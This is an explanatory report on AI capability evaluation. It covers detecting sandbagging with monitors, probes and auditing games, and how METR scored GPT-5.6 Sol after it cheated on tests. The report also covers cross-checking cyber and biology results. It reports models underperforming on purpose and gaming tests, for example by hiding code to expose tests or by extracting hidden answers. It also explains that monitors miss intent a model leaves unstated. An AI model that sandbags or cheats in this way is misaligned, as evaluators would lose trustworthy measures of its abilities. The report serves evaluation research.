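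The bigger problem is that these monitors mostly depend on the model writing down what it intends. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is sandbagging, and the monitors would expose 80 per cent of sandbagging models that write down their intention. If all sandbagging models do so, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If only half do, the monitors expose 40 per cent of sandbagging models, and finding nothing lowers the chance to about 6 per cent. If none do, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

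Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can in principle detect an intention the model doesn't express. In AISI's experiments on small models, probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read the output became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a complex task with tools, both methods lost accuracy. One likely reason is that hard tasks lead to more honest mistakes, which a monitor can confuse with deliberate ones. According to the overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probes also vary from model to model and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

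### Bringing out hidden ability by training

The most demanding published test of these methods is reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to find the sandbaggers. Two were password-locked, so they performed badly unless the prompt contained a secret password. With the password, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task, which proved that it had the ability. The other three did not sandbag but were given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

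The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. The sandbaggers were especially hard to spot because the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the second team found the sandbagger it had missed, but this raised its score only to two out of five, the same as it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

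Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. After fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both sandbagging models showed their full ability. Training on other tasks or against refusals did not have this effect. Fine-tuning on the single answer was a poor way to detect sandbagging because it also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging.

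False alarms matter less to an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do. Training on one example can hardly teach a model a new skill, so a large improvement afterwards suggests that the first score was too low. The evaluator can report the higher score without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. This argument weakens with more examples, because the training may then teach the ability that the test is meant to measure.

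Success with two models is also weak evidence, since it is compatible with a method that works as little as 16 per cent of the time. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Their tests had clear correct answers, but demonstrations of a long cyberattack or a difficult laboratory procedure are expensive to produce. Outside evaluators may not be allowed to train the model.

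Other methods act directly on a model's internal activity. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) presents one, but notes that the method requires access to the model's weights and that anyone with that access can already bring out hidden ability by fine-tuning. The paper also warns that a bad actor could use the same knowledge to train sandbagging that resists such methods.

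Even developers with full access to a model don't always fine-tune it on the tasks being tested. Anthropic didn't when it tested whether Mythos Preview could evade safeguards, and it lists the remaining risk of sandbagging among the reasons for its limited confidence in the results.

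## When may a run be excluded, and what does exclusion do to the result?

When a review finds that a model cheated in a run or that a tool broke, evaluators still have to decide what to do with the score. They can keep it, change it to a failure or drop the run. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it calculated the result all three ways, and the highest estimate of the model's ability was more than twenty times the lowest.

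### How METR fits a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times. It sets the length of most tasks by timing skilled people whom it pays to do them, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times.

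METR marks each run as a pass or a fail, then fits this curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is one half. The slope, β, sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, when plotted against the logarithm of task length, where every doubling covers the same distance. METR picks the *h* and β that make the model's actual passes and fails most likely. It also gives less weight to tasks that belong to a large family of similar ones, as explained in its note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

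In that note, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. A horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 give a curve much like that model's:

| Task length | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success | 91% | 82% | 66% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

Because the curve falls slowly, small changes in the success rate change the horizon a lot. If the model's success rate on 12-hour tasks were ten percentage points higher and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would double to about 24 hours.

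### Why a few long tasks decide the result

A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so they provide little evidence about the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. The best evidence comes from tasks it sometimes fails, and METR has few of those. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. Only 5 of the 228 are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

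The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. When METR (2026) announced the current task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR thinks 80 per cent of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true lengths. The longest estimates are probably too long on average, for the same reason that extreme scores tend to shrink on a rerun.

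METR's note shows how much a few tasks can change a result. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training, and METR recalculated every horizon without them. Most changed by 5 to 10 per cent, but the figure for Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, or almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a handful of optimisation tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 passed four of these in 86 to 100 per cent of its runs, while Opus 4.5 had passed them in 0 to 50 per cent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR regards the scores as legitimate, but leaving those tasks out would still have been a reasonable rule.

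A few failures can have the opposite effect. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 per cent of tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. It failed every task of two to four hours, and these failures lowered the whole curve.

An evaluator who dismisses failures on short tasks as glitches can end up with a lower estimate of the model's ability. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

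The shape of the curve is also an assumption. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

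As a result, error margins are wide. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence for an upper limit.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests it was supposed to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but this time it also published the results under the other two rules.

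| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The rule determines how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours it is about level with Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and behind Claude Mythos Preview, which METR puts at 16 hours or more. At 71 hours or above, it would be far ahead of both.

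The upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks, and no task in the set takes longer than 30 hours. METR explains that dropping the cheating runs left it with no data on several informative long tasks. With so few results on long tasks, the curve can cross the 50 per cent line almost anywhere. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the gap between METR's figures to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 when they put on boots. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it based its judgement of Sol's abilities on other evidence.

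An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, reportedly showed a similar but smaller gap. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives a horizon of about 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours with it counted as success. The first figure would put the model well behind Opus 4.6, and the second would put it slightly ahead. Both need confirmation because the article is AI-generated, attributes them to an unnamed observer, and wrongly describes the time horizon as the time a model can operate on its own. METR added GPT-5.4 to its chart on 10 April 2026, but the accompanying text doesn't mention two separate figures.

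The ratio between the two scores is about 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and at least 24 for Sol. This ratio is a poor measure of how often a model cheats, because it is usually higher not only for models that cheat more but also for those that cheat on longer tasks, where each result has more influence on the curve. Measurement problems also extend beyond cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

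### Why dropping runs is not neutral

Dropping a cheating run may look like the fair choice, since it gives the model neither credit nor blame. But it treats the run as if it would otherwise have turned out like the runs that remain. This is unlikely when cheating is concentrated in the hardest tasks. Consider a model with these results:

| Tasks | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs |
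| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, 10 runs | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Long, 10 runs | 1 | 3 | 6 |

If the evaluators count cheating as failure, the model succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, or 50 per cent. If they drop the six cheating runs, it succeeds in 10 of 14, or 71 per cent. Much of that increase arises because all six dropped runs were on long tasks, which leaves ten runs on short tasks and only four on long ones. If the six had succeeded at the same rate as the other long runs, 25 per cent, the overall rate would be only 57.5 per cent.

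Evaluators can correct for the mix of tasks by calculating a success rate for each kind of task before averaging. METR's curve does something similar by relating success to task length. But neither method can replace the results of a task on which the model cheated in every run.

Correcting for the mix leaves a second bias, among runs of the same task. A model may try a task honestly and cheat only when it gets stuck. Most of the runs that evaluators drop would then otherwise have failed, so the remaining runs make the model look better than it is. Another model may cheat at once on tasks it could have done honestly. Opus 4.8 seems to have done this on the Cybench challenges, where a plain rule against cheating raised its clean successes from 8 to 20. For such a model, counting cheating as failure badly understates its ability.

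Statisticians call results "missing at random" if, among comparable runs, the missing ones would have turned out like the rest. Transcripts can help evaluators judge whether this is plausible for excluded runs. A model that cheats after fifty failed attempts to fix a bug would probably have failed anyway, but cheating in the second step gives no evidence of whether the model would have succeeded.

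### Limits that need no guess about the missing runs

Evaluators don't have to guess what would have happened in the cheating runs. They can calculate the result for the two extreme cases. If a model makes ten runs of a task, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats, the possible scores are:

| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Calculation | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
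| Count as failures | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Drop | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 | 70% |

If the model had been unable to cheat, between zero and four of those four runs would have succeeded. The success rate for all ten runs would then have been between 30 and 70 per cent, whatever made the model cheat. The 50 per cent figure is correct only if exactly two of the four would have succeeded.

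These limits are often enough for a decision. If the threshold is 20 per cent, the model is above it under every rule, and evaluators needn't argue about the four runs. If the threshold is 50 per cent, they need more evidence.

The limits allow for the missing results but not for chance. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the exact 95 per cent interval is 7 to 65 per cent, and with 7 successes it is 35 to 93 per cent. Allowing for both kinds of uncertainty, the model's long-run success rate could be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent. The limits are also correct only if reviewers found all the cheating. If they missed a cheat among the three successes counted as honest, the lower limit drops from 30 to 20 per cent.

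Rerunning the test with the loophole closed can narrow the range. If ten new runs produce four legitimate successes, five failures and one case of cheating by a new method, the range becomes 40 to 50 per cent.

Rerunning only the four runs with cheating saves money but can inflate the result. Suppose the model's honest success rate is 30 per cent and it cheats only when it is about to fail. Its three successes are then already counted, and all four runs with cheating would otherwise have been failures. Replacing those four with new runs would add 1.2 successes on average, bringing the total to 4.2 out of ten, or 42 per cent. Rerunning all ten would give the correct 30 per cent on average.

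The same reasoning applies to time horizons, except that more successes don't always raise a horizon as they do a success rate. The altered Opus 4.6 data showed that more successes on short tasks can lower it. If Sol cheated on some short tasks that it could have done honestly, its true horizon could therefore lie outside the range METR gave. METR's account suggests that cheating on long tasks had most of the effect, so 11.3 and 270 hours are probably reasonable limits before allowing for chance.

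### The rules evaluators use

No single rule covers every kind of faulty run, and the common ones err in different directions.

| Evaluator | Kind of run | Treatment | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | cheating | failure | too low if the model could have succeeded honestly |
| Anthropic | validation exception, an error while checking a result | excluded | too high if the model's own mistakes cause the errors |
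| Mustahsan and colleagues | timeout or unrecoverable error | wrong answer | too low if a slow or faulty service is to blame |

Mustahsan and colleagues justify their rule on the grounds that, in real use, an answer that never arrives doesn't help a customer. That argument is sound for someone choosing a search tool, but it is weaker for a test of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker whose session times out can often start another. If a model has 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 timeouts, its score is 40 per cent with the timeouts counted as failures and 50 per cent with them excluded. Had all the timed-out runs finished, the score would have been between 40 and 60 per cent.

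Excluding runs that time out can inflate a model's score, because hard tasks take longer and the excluded runs may be ones the model was likely to fail. A time limit can also distort a comparison between models, because a slow, careful model will reach it more often than a quick one.

Whether Anthropic's rule is neutral depends on what caused each exception. Excluding trials in which the checking software crashed at random removes noise, but excluding trials in which it crashed because the model produced unusable output removes some of the model's failures. A count of exceptions for each model would help readers judge, since a fault unrelated to the model should affect all models about equally.

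METR's rule prevents a model from raising its score by cheating. But the rule gives a lower limit on what the model can do, and a developer who wants to show that a model stays below a capability threshold needs an upper limit. For that purpose, the relevant figure for Sol is the one over 270 hours, which is too high to rule anything out, so METR needed other evidence.

### What a formal outlier test can show

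Evaluators might want a statistical rule that removes extreme readings without argument, and Grubbs' test is a standard one. It takes the reading farthest from the mean and divides that distance by the standard deviation of all the readings. If the result exceeds a critical value, the reading counts as an outlier. That value is 2.29 for ten readings and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

The ten kernel speedups used earlier to compare the mean and the median were 150, 155, 160, 165, 170, 180, 190, 195, 200 and 435. Their mean is 200 and their standard deviation is 84.3. The highest is 235 above the mean, so the test gives 235 / 84.3, or 2.79, and 435× counts as an outlier.

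The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that, apart from the suspect reading, they come from a single normal distribution, which may not be true of speedups. If the best run had reached 260× instead of 435×, the result would be 2.41, and the run would still be an outlier. But a speedup is the original running time divided by the new one, so the same test can be done on the running times. If the original code took one second, the ten new times would range from 3.8 to 6.7 milliseconds, and the test would give 2.10, too low for the run to count as an outlier. In that case, whether the run is an outlier would depend on whether the evaluators tested speedups or running times, even though the two are equivalent.

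Grubbs' test also looks for only one outlier at a time. If a second run out of the ten had reached 435× instead of 200×, the standard deviation would rise to 112 and the test's result would fall to 1.88. The test would therefore count a discovery as an outlier if one run made it, but not if two did. Other tests can look for several outliers at once, but evaluators then have to choose how many to look for.

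The outlier test is useless for pass-or-fail results. One success in ten runs gives a test statistic of 2.85, the highest value possible with ten readings, so a lone success would always count as an outlier. In an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, that success may be the most important result.

Even when all the assumptions of Grubbs' test hold, a positive result means only that a reading this extreme would be unlikely if every run came from the same normal distribution. The cause could be a timing fault, cheating or a better kernel design. Evaluators can use the test to choose which transcripts to read first, but they learn the cause by reading them.

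### What drug companies must do before discarding a result

Pharmaceutical companies faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. When a laboratory test result for a batch of medicine falls outside its specification, the company has a financial reason to conclude that the test was wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it expects companies to handle such results in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2006, revised 2022).

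The laboratory analyst and a supervisor first look for a cause by checking the method, instruments and calculations. They keep the original test solutions so they can examine them again. If they find a clear laboratory error, they may replace the result with a retest, but they keep the original data. If they find none, a passing retest doesn't cancel the failure. The company has to widen its investigation to the manufacturing process and consider every result, good and bad, when it decides whether to release the batch.

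The FDA also expects companies to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not to change it in response to the results. Otherwise they could keep testing until a sample passed, which is known as testing into compliance. A sample with a 20 per cent chance of passing each test has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. The FDA also points out that outlier tests don't identify the cause of an extreme chemical result, so a company shouldn't use them to invalidate the result.

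Most of this carries over to AI testing. An evaluator who discards a high score without finding a cheat or a fault does what the FDA tells laboratories not to do. Unlimited reruns are also a risk here, although the temptation is the opposite one, to repeat a successful run until the model fails. A model that succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time will fail a single rerun four times out of five, so evaluators who let that rerun replace the original result will usually miss a real ability.

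Unlike repeated measurements of a medicine, a model's runs can differ widely without any error. A well-mixed sample of medicine has one true strength, so two very different measurements suggest an error in one of them. For a model, a 30 per cent success rate is enough to explain three successes and seven failures. Evaluators who searched for an error behind every disagreement would waste most of their time. They need to look for a cause when a result falls outside the normal spread between runs, or when it could change a decision about safety.

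Enforcement also differs, since the FDA can inspect a drug company's records and act against it, while AI developers and their outside testers mostly follow their own rules. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not alter its conclusions. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

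### Checking low scores as well as high ones

Evaluators can bias a result, even with a careful search for faults, if they check only the runs whose scores they dislike. Suppose a model should have succeeded in 40 of 100 runs, but faults turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures. The measured rate is still 40 per cent. If evaluators check only the successes, they will find the five false ones and lower the rate to 35 per cent. Each correction is right, but the result is less accurate than before. Checking the failures too would have brought the rate back to 40 per cent.

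Checking only failures pushes the result up instead, as METR acknowledged when it did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To avoid both biases, evaluators can review every run. If that isn't practical, they can review the same share of successes and failures, chosen at random, plus the highest and lowest readings. They can also leave the decision about whether a run is valid to someone who doesn't know how close the model is to a threshold.

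Setting exclusion rules before the test removes another source of bias. METR's note on Opus 4.6 shows how much freedom evaluators have if they wait. Leaving out the public tasks lowers that model's time horizon by 40 per cent, fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent, and capping task lengths at eight hours lowers them by 10 to 15 per cent. An evaluator who saw these results first could defend any figure from about 7 to 12 hours. METR kept its standard method for the headline figure and published the alternatives beside it.

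A written rule should state which faults make a run invalid, how such a run counts in the score, who settles disputes and how many reruns are allowed. It can't list every way to cheat, since models keep finding new ones. When reviewers find a case the rule doesn't cover, they can add it to the rule, apply the addition to every model in the comparison and tell readers they made the change after seeing the results.

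Publishing the result with and without the excluded runs lets readers see how much it depends on the exclusion rule. A single pair of totals can hide a task on which every run was invalid, as happened with several of Sol's long tasks. A count of successes, failures and excluded runs for each task would reveal such tasks. METR puts the analysis code and raw data for its time horizon chart online, so people who disagree with its treatment of a run can change its score and refit the curve.

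## What if two tests of the same capability disagree?

Repeated runs, transcript review and exclusion rules improve a single test, but they can't show whether a different test of the same capability would give the same result, so evaluators also compare methods. A developer may have results from question sets, automated tasks, red-teaming (experts probing the model for harmful help), uplift trials and outside testing. Each method can overstate or understate the capability.

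| Method | Why the model may look too capable | Why it may look too weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question sets | answers leaked into its training data | wrong answer key |
| Automated tasks | shortcuts, lenient grader | poor harness, broken tools |
| Expert red-teaming | experts miss errors outside their field | experts don't find the prompts that work |
| Uplift trials | participants know more than the users of concern | too little time or practice with the model |
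| Outside testers | they reuse the developer's tasks or tools | limited access, or an earlier version of the model |

### Why agreement between different methods counts for more

The reasoning behind such comparisons comes from psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, defined reliability as agreement between measurements of the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Ten runs of one task that all give the same result are therefore evidence only of reliability. Agreement between independent methods became known as convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske also required discriminant validity, which means that a test should not correlate too strongly with tests of other traits.

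In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that every score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. In one of their examples, from a 1930s study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of one another for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. But their ratings for courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The high figure probably came mostly from the way children rate classmates, and a researcher who used only ratings would not have noticed.

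The same problem affects how much evaluators learn from a second test. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and they give it two tests. A model with the ability would pass each test 80 per cent of the time, and a model without it would pass each 10 per cent of the time because of some fault. One pass raises the evaluators' estimate to 47 per cent. If the faults in the two tests are unrelated, a second pass raises the estimate to 88 per cent. If half of the false passes come from a fault that affects both tests, the second pass raises it only to about 57 per cent.

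### How tests come to share a fault

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 AI benchmarks and 53 models. They checked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept rank the models in the same order. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they also tested whether a shared concept or a shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, better predicted agreement. A shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly (coefficient 0.275) as a shared concept (0.138). For example, one multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free answers. When they divided formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept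 disappeared.

These were ordinary benchmarks with a single exchange per question, so the coefficients may not apply to long cyber tasks. The result still suggests that two tests with similar graders provide less evidence than two independent tests would.

Agreement between tests can also come from general ability. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as benchmarks within either group agreed with each other. A model that improves on both a cyber test and a biology test may have improved generally. The shared improvement is useful to know about, but it is weak evidence about either specialised skill.

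Other shared faults are easier to trace. The bug that cut models off at 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's tests could have lowered several scores, and evaluators might have taken each low score as confirmation of the others. A published walkthrough for a cyber challenge can inflate the result of every evaluator who uses that challenge and allows web searches. Before counting two results as separate evidence, evaluators can list what the tests have in common, including the harness, the grader, the source of the tasks and the version of the model.

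### Google's two sets of cyber challenges

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) contains two very different results for the model's cyber ability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set, v1, but completed none of the 13 challenges in a newer set, v2, from start to finish.

Google built both sets with the same outside company. The v1 challenges each test a single skill that could be a bottleneck for an attacker, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The v2 challenges simulate whole attacks, in which the model might have to scout a target, exploit a weakness, map the network and then exploit a second weakness. Google developed v2 because it expected v1 to become too easy.

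The model could run commands and Python scripts and search the web. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt captured the flag, and lists 75 attempts per challenge for Gemini 3 Pro. On two of the 11 solved challenges, the model found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts and counted both, judging that the shortcuts made the work only slightly easier and that the model could probably have managed without them. Without those two, the score would have been 9 of 12.

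The earlier Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12, but the results aren't directly comparable because Google gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools and more steps per attempt. Google cared more about measuring the newest model well than about keeping conditions constant.

With 75 attempts, a model doesn't need to be reliable to score well. If it succeeded in only 3 per cent of attempts at each hard challenge, it would still solve about 11 of the 12. The two scores may not conflict, because one level of skill could produce both. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing any single stage of an attack. It would almost certainly solve a one-stage challenge at least once in 75 attempts. A four-stage attack would succeed in only one attempt out of 10,000, so the model would have a 91 per cent chance of solving none of 13 such challenges, even with 75 attempts at each. Real stages differ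 in difficulty, and a model can often retry a stage within an attempt, so these figures are only illustrative.

Google concluded that the v1 score put Gemini 3 Pro above its alert threshold, which prompts a closer look, but that preliminary v2 results confirmed the model was below the critical capability level. It kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution. Outside testers found a similar earlier version of the model faster than people at some well-defined tasks but weaker on hard ones. Google considered this consistent with its own results.

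The v2 result is less decisive than Google's wording suggests. Google defines the critical level as enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A model can provide that help without completing a whole attack, if the attacker does the difficult planning and uses the model for individual skills. Google expects even partial automation of these skills to make attacks cheaper. The v2 score is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably carry out such attacks alone, but v1 may be a better measure of its value to a skilled person. It would help to know how many stages the model completed in each v2 challenge, because a model that fails at the last stage is much more useful than one that fails at the first.

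### What would explain the gap?

The older set may be saturated, meaning models solve so much of it that it no longer separates a strong model from a much stronger one. Poor elicitation may have lowered the score on the newer set, so that the model would do better with other tools or more time. Or the two sets may measure different abilities, such as technical skill and planning over a long attack. A further test would give a different result under each explanation.

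| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v1 is saturated | add attacks with two or three stages and report the success rate per attempt | the rate falls steadily as stages are added |
| Elicitation on v2 is poor | repeat v2 with a better harness, more steps or several agents | the model completes some of the attacks |
| The sets measure different abilities | start the model at each stage of a v2 attack, with the earlier stages already done | it usually completes single stages but never the whole attack |

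In the last test in the table, if the model completed each of four stages 70 per cent of the time when it started at that stage, it should complete the whole attack in about 24 per cent of attempts. Seventy-five failures in a row would then be almost impossible by chance, so something must go wrong when the stages are joined. The model may plan badly, or the harness may lose information between stages. Giving the model a better way to store notes would help to show which explanation is right.

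Testing more models on both sets would also help. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 paper, treats a capability as something evaluators cannot measure directly and must infer from scores that move together. If models that do better on v1 also get further in v2, the two sets probably draw on much the same ability at different levels of difficulty. If the models rank differently on v2, the sets probably don't. This comparison requires partial scores on v2, because models that all score zero can't be ranked.

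A test's content matters as well as its difficulty. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term content validity for whether a test's tasks represent all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. The v2 set covers all seven attack types in Google's framework, more than v1 does, so unfamiliar kinds of attack could explain some of the gap. Averaging the two sets into 11 of 25, or 44 per cent, would hide these differences in content and difficulty.

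Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, answers only part of the question. It reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on reasoning, did considerably worse once Google accounted for its cost, and even large amounts of computation did not reveal greater ability. More thinking time alone therefore seems unlikely to close the gap, though better tools might. The card gives no score for either set, so readers can't tell whether the model completed any of the 13 attacks.

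### Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview disagree in a similar way, but they come from a wider range of methods. The tests in this table mainly concern known biological weapons.

| Test | Who or what was tested | Result | Mark for a notable result | Reached? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two long virology tasks | the model with tools | 0.81 and 0.94 | above 0.80 | yes, on both |
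| Virology questions with images | the model | 0.574 | 0.221, the expert average | yes |
| Protocol for making a difficult virus | 12 biologists with the model | 4.3 critical failures out of 18 | below 1.8 | no |
| Expert red-teaming | the model, probed by more than a dozen experts | median grade of 2 out of 4 | 2 | yes |

In the protocol trial, Anthropic compared the 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview with ten who used Opus 4.6 and six who had only the internet. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group, and it averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. The groups are small, but chance is unlikely to explain why the Mythos Preview group didn't get below the 1.8 mark, because even its best protocol had two critical failures.

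The participants might have failed to use the model's full capability. Anthropic tested this by having the model write the protocol without a human partner, using more tools. Five such runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, with three to five in each. These results were similar to the participants', so it is unlikely that the participants were the main limitation, although the model might still do better with a better harness.

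A difference in strictness may explain much of the disagreement. The protocols had an average of 4.3 critical failures, which means they avoided about 76 per cent of the possible ones. That is not far from the 0.81 on the first virology task, though the comparison is rough because the scales aren't equivalent. But the trial's pass mark requires avoiding more than 90 per cent, while the automated tasks require only a score above 0.80. Evaluators could test this explanation by also grading the model's answers to the automated tasks for critical failures. If answers that score above 0.80 usually contain several, the two methods give consistent results and differ only in their pass marks. If they contain almost none, the virus protocol probably requires knowledge that the automated tasks don't cover.

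On the image questions, by contrast, Opus 4.6 had already scored 0.483, more than twice the expert average, so evaluators no longer learn much when a new model beats that average. The questions are still hard enough for scores to improve.

The methods give more consistent results about whether a model has improved than about how capable it is. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on both virology tasks, the image questions and the protocol trial. It did worse only on the DNA-screening test, where neither model could reliably design fragments that both passed screening and assembled. Campbell and Fiske's convergent validity concerns whether measurements rise and fall together, so these results support the claim that Mythos Preview is better at biology than its predecessor. They can't show whether it crosses a threshold, which also depends on where Anthropic set each mark.

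The comparison is also weaker because the automated scores are the highest from several snapshots, while Anthropic ran the protocol trial and red-teaming on one earlier snapshot. Anthropic judged that snapshot comparable to the released model partly from its automated scores. If the automated tests don't measure the skills that matter in the trial, they could also have missed a difference in those skills between the snapshots.

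Although the model missed the mark on the protocol test, Anthropic still applied safeguards because, it said, it was hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It judged the remaining risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". That is a sensible response to mixed evidence, particularly as the median expert thought the model would save an expert meaningful time.

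Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons, and here the different methods agreed more closely. No expert gave the model the top grade. In a separate trial, none of ten biologists used it to produce a plan that graders judged both greatly improved and likely to succeed. Experts and graders independently reported that the model tended to elaborate on bad ideas instead of challenging them. The main contrary result came from a test of designing biological sequences, where the model averaged in the top quarter of human participants. Anthropic regards that skill as necessary but not sufficient for work on novel weapons.

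### When the second test comes from the developer

METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated. METR (2026) instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it judged that Sol's software and research abilities were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art". It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement, the highest level in OpenAI's safety policy.

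This brought in evidence from other tests, but it came from OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome and could choose which scores to share. METR's report doesn't list the scores, so readers can't check how well the tests cover AI research or what harnesses OpenAI used.

Sol may have cheated on those benchmarks as well. But METR used the scores to argue that Sol was not far ahead, and cheating would raise Sol's scores, so undetected cheating by Sol would not undermine that argument. Poor elicitation or a selective choice of benchmarks would undermine it, because either could hide an unusual strength.

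Results published after METR's report provide a partial check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol below the High level for self-improvement, and therefore below Critical. This fits METR's conclusion but comes from the same company. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, likewise judged Sol a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but short of Mythos. He relied on OpenAI's card, so his judgement doesn't add a separate measurement.

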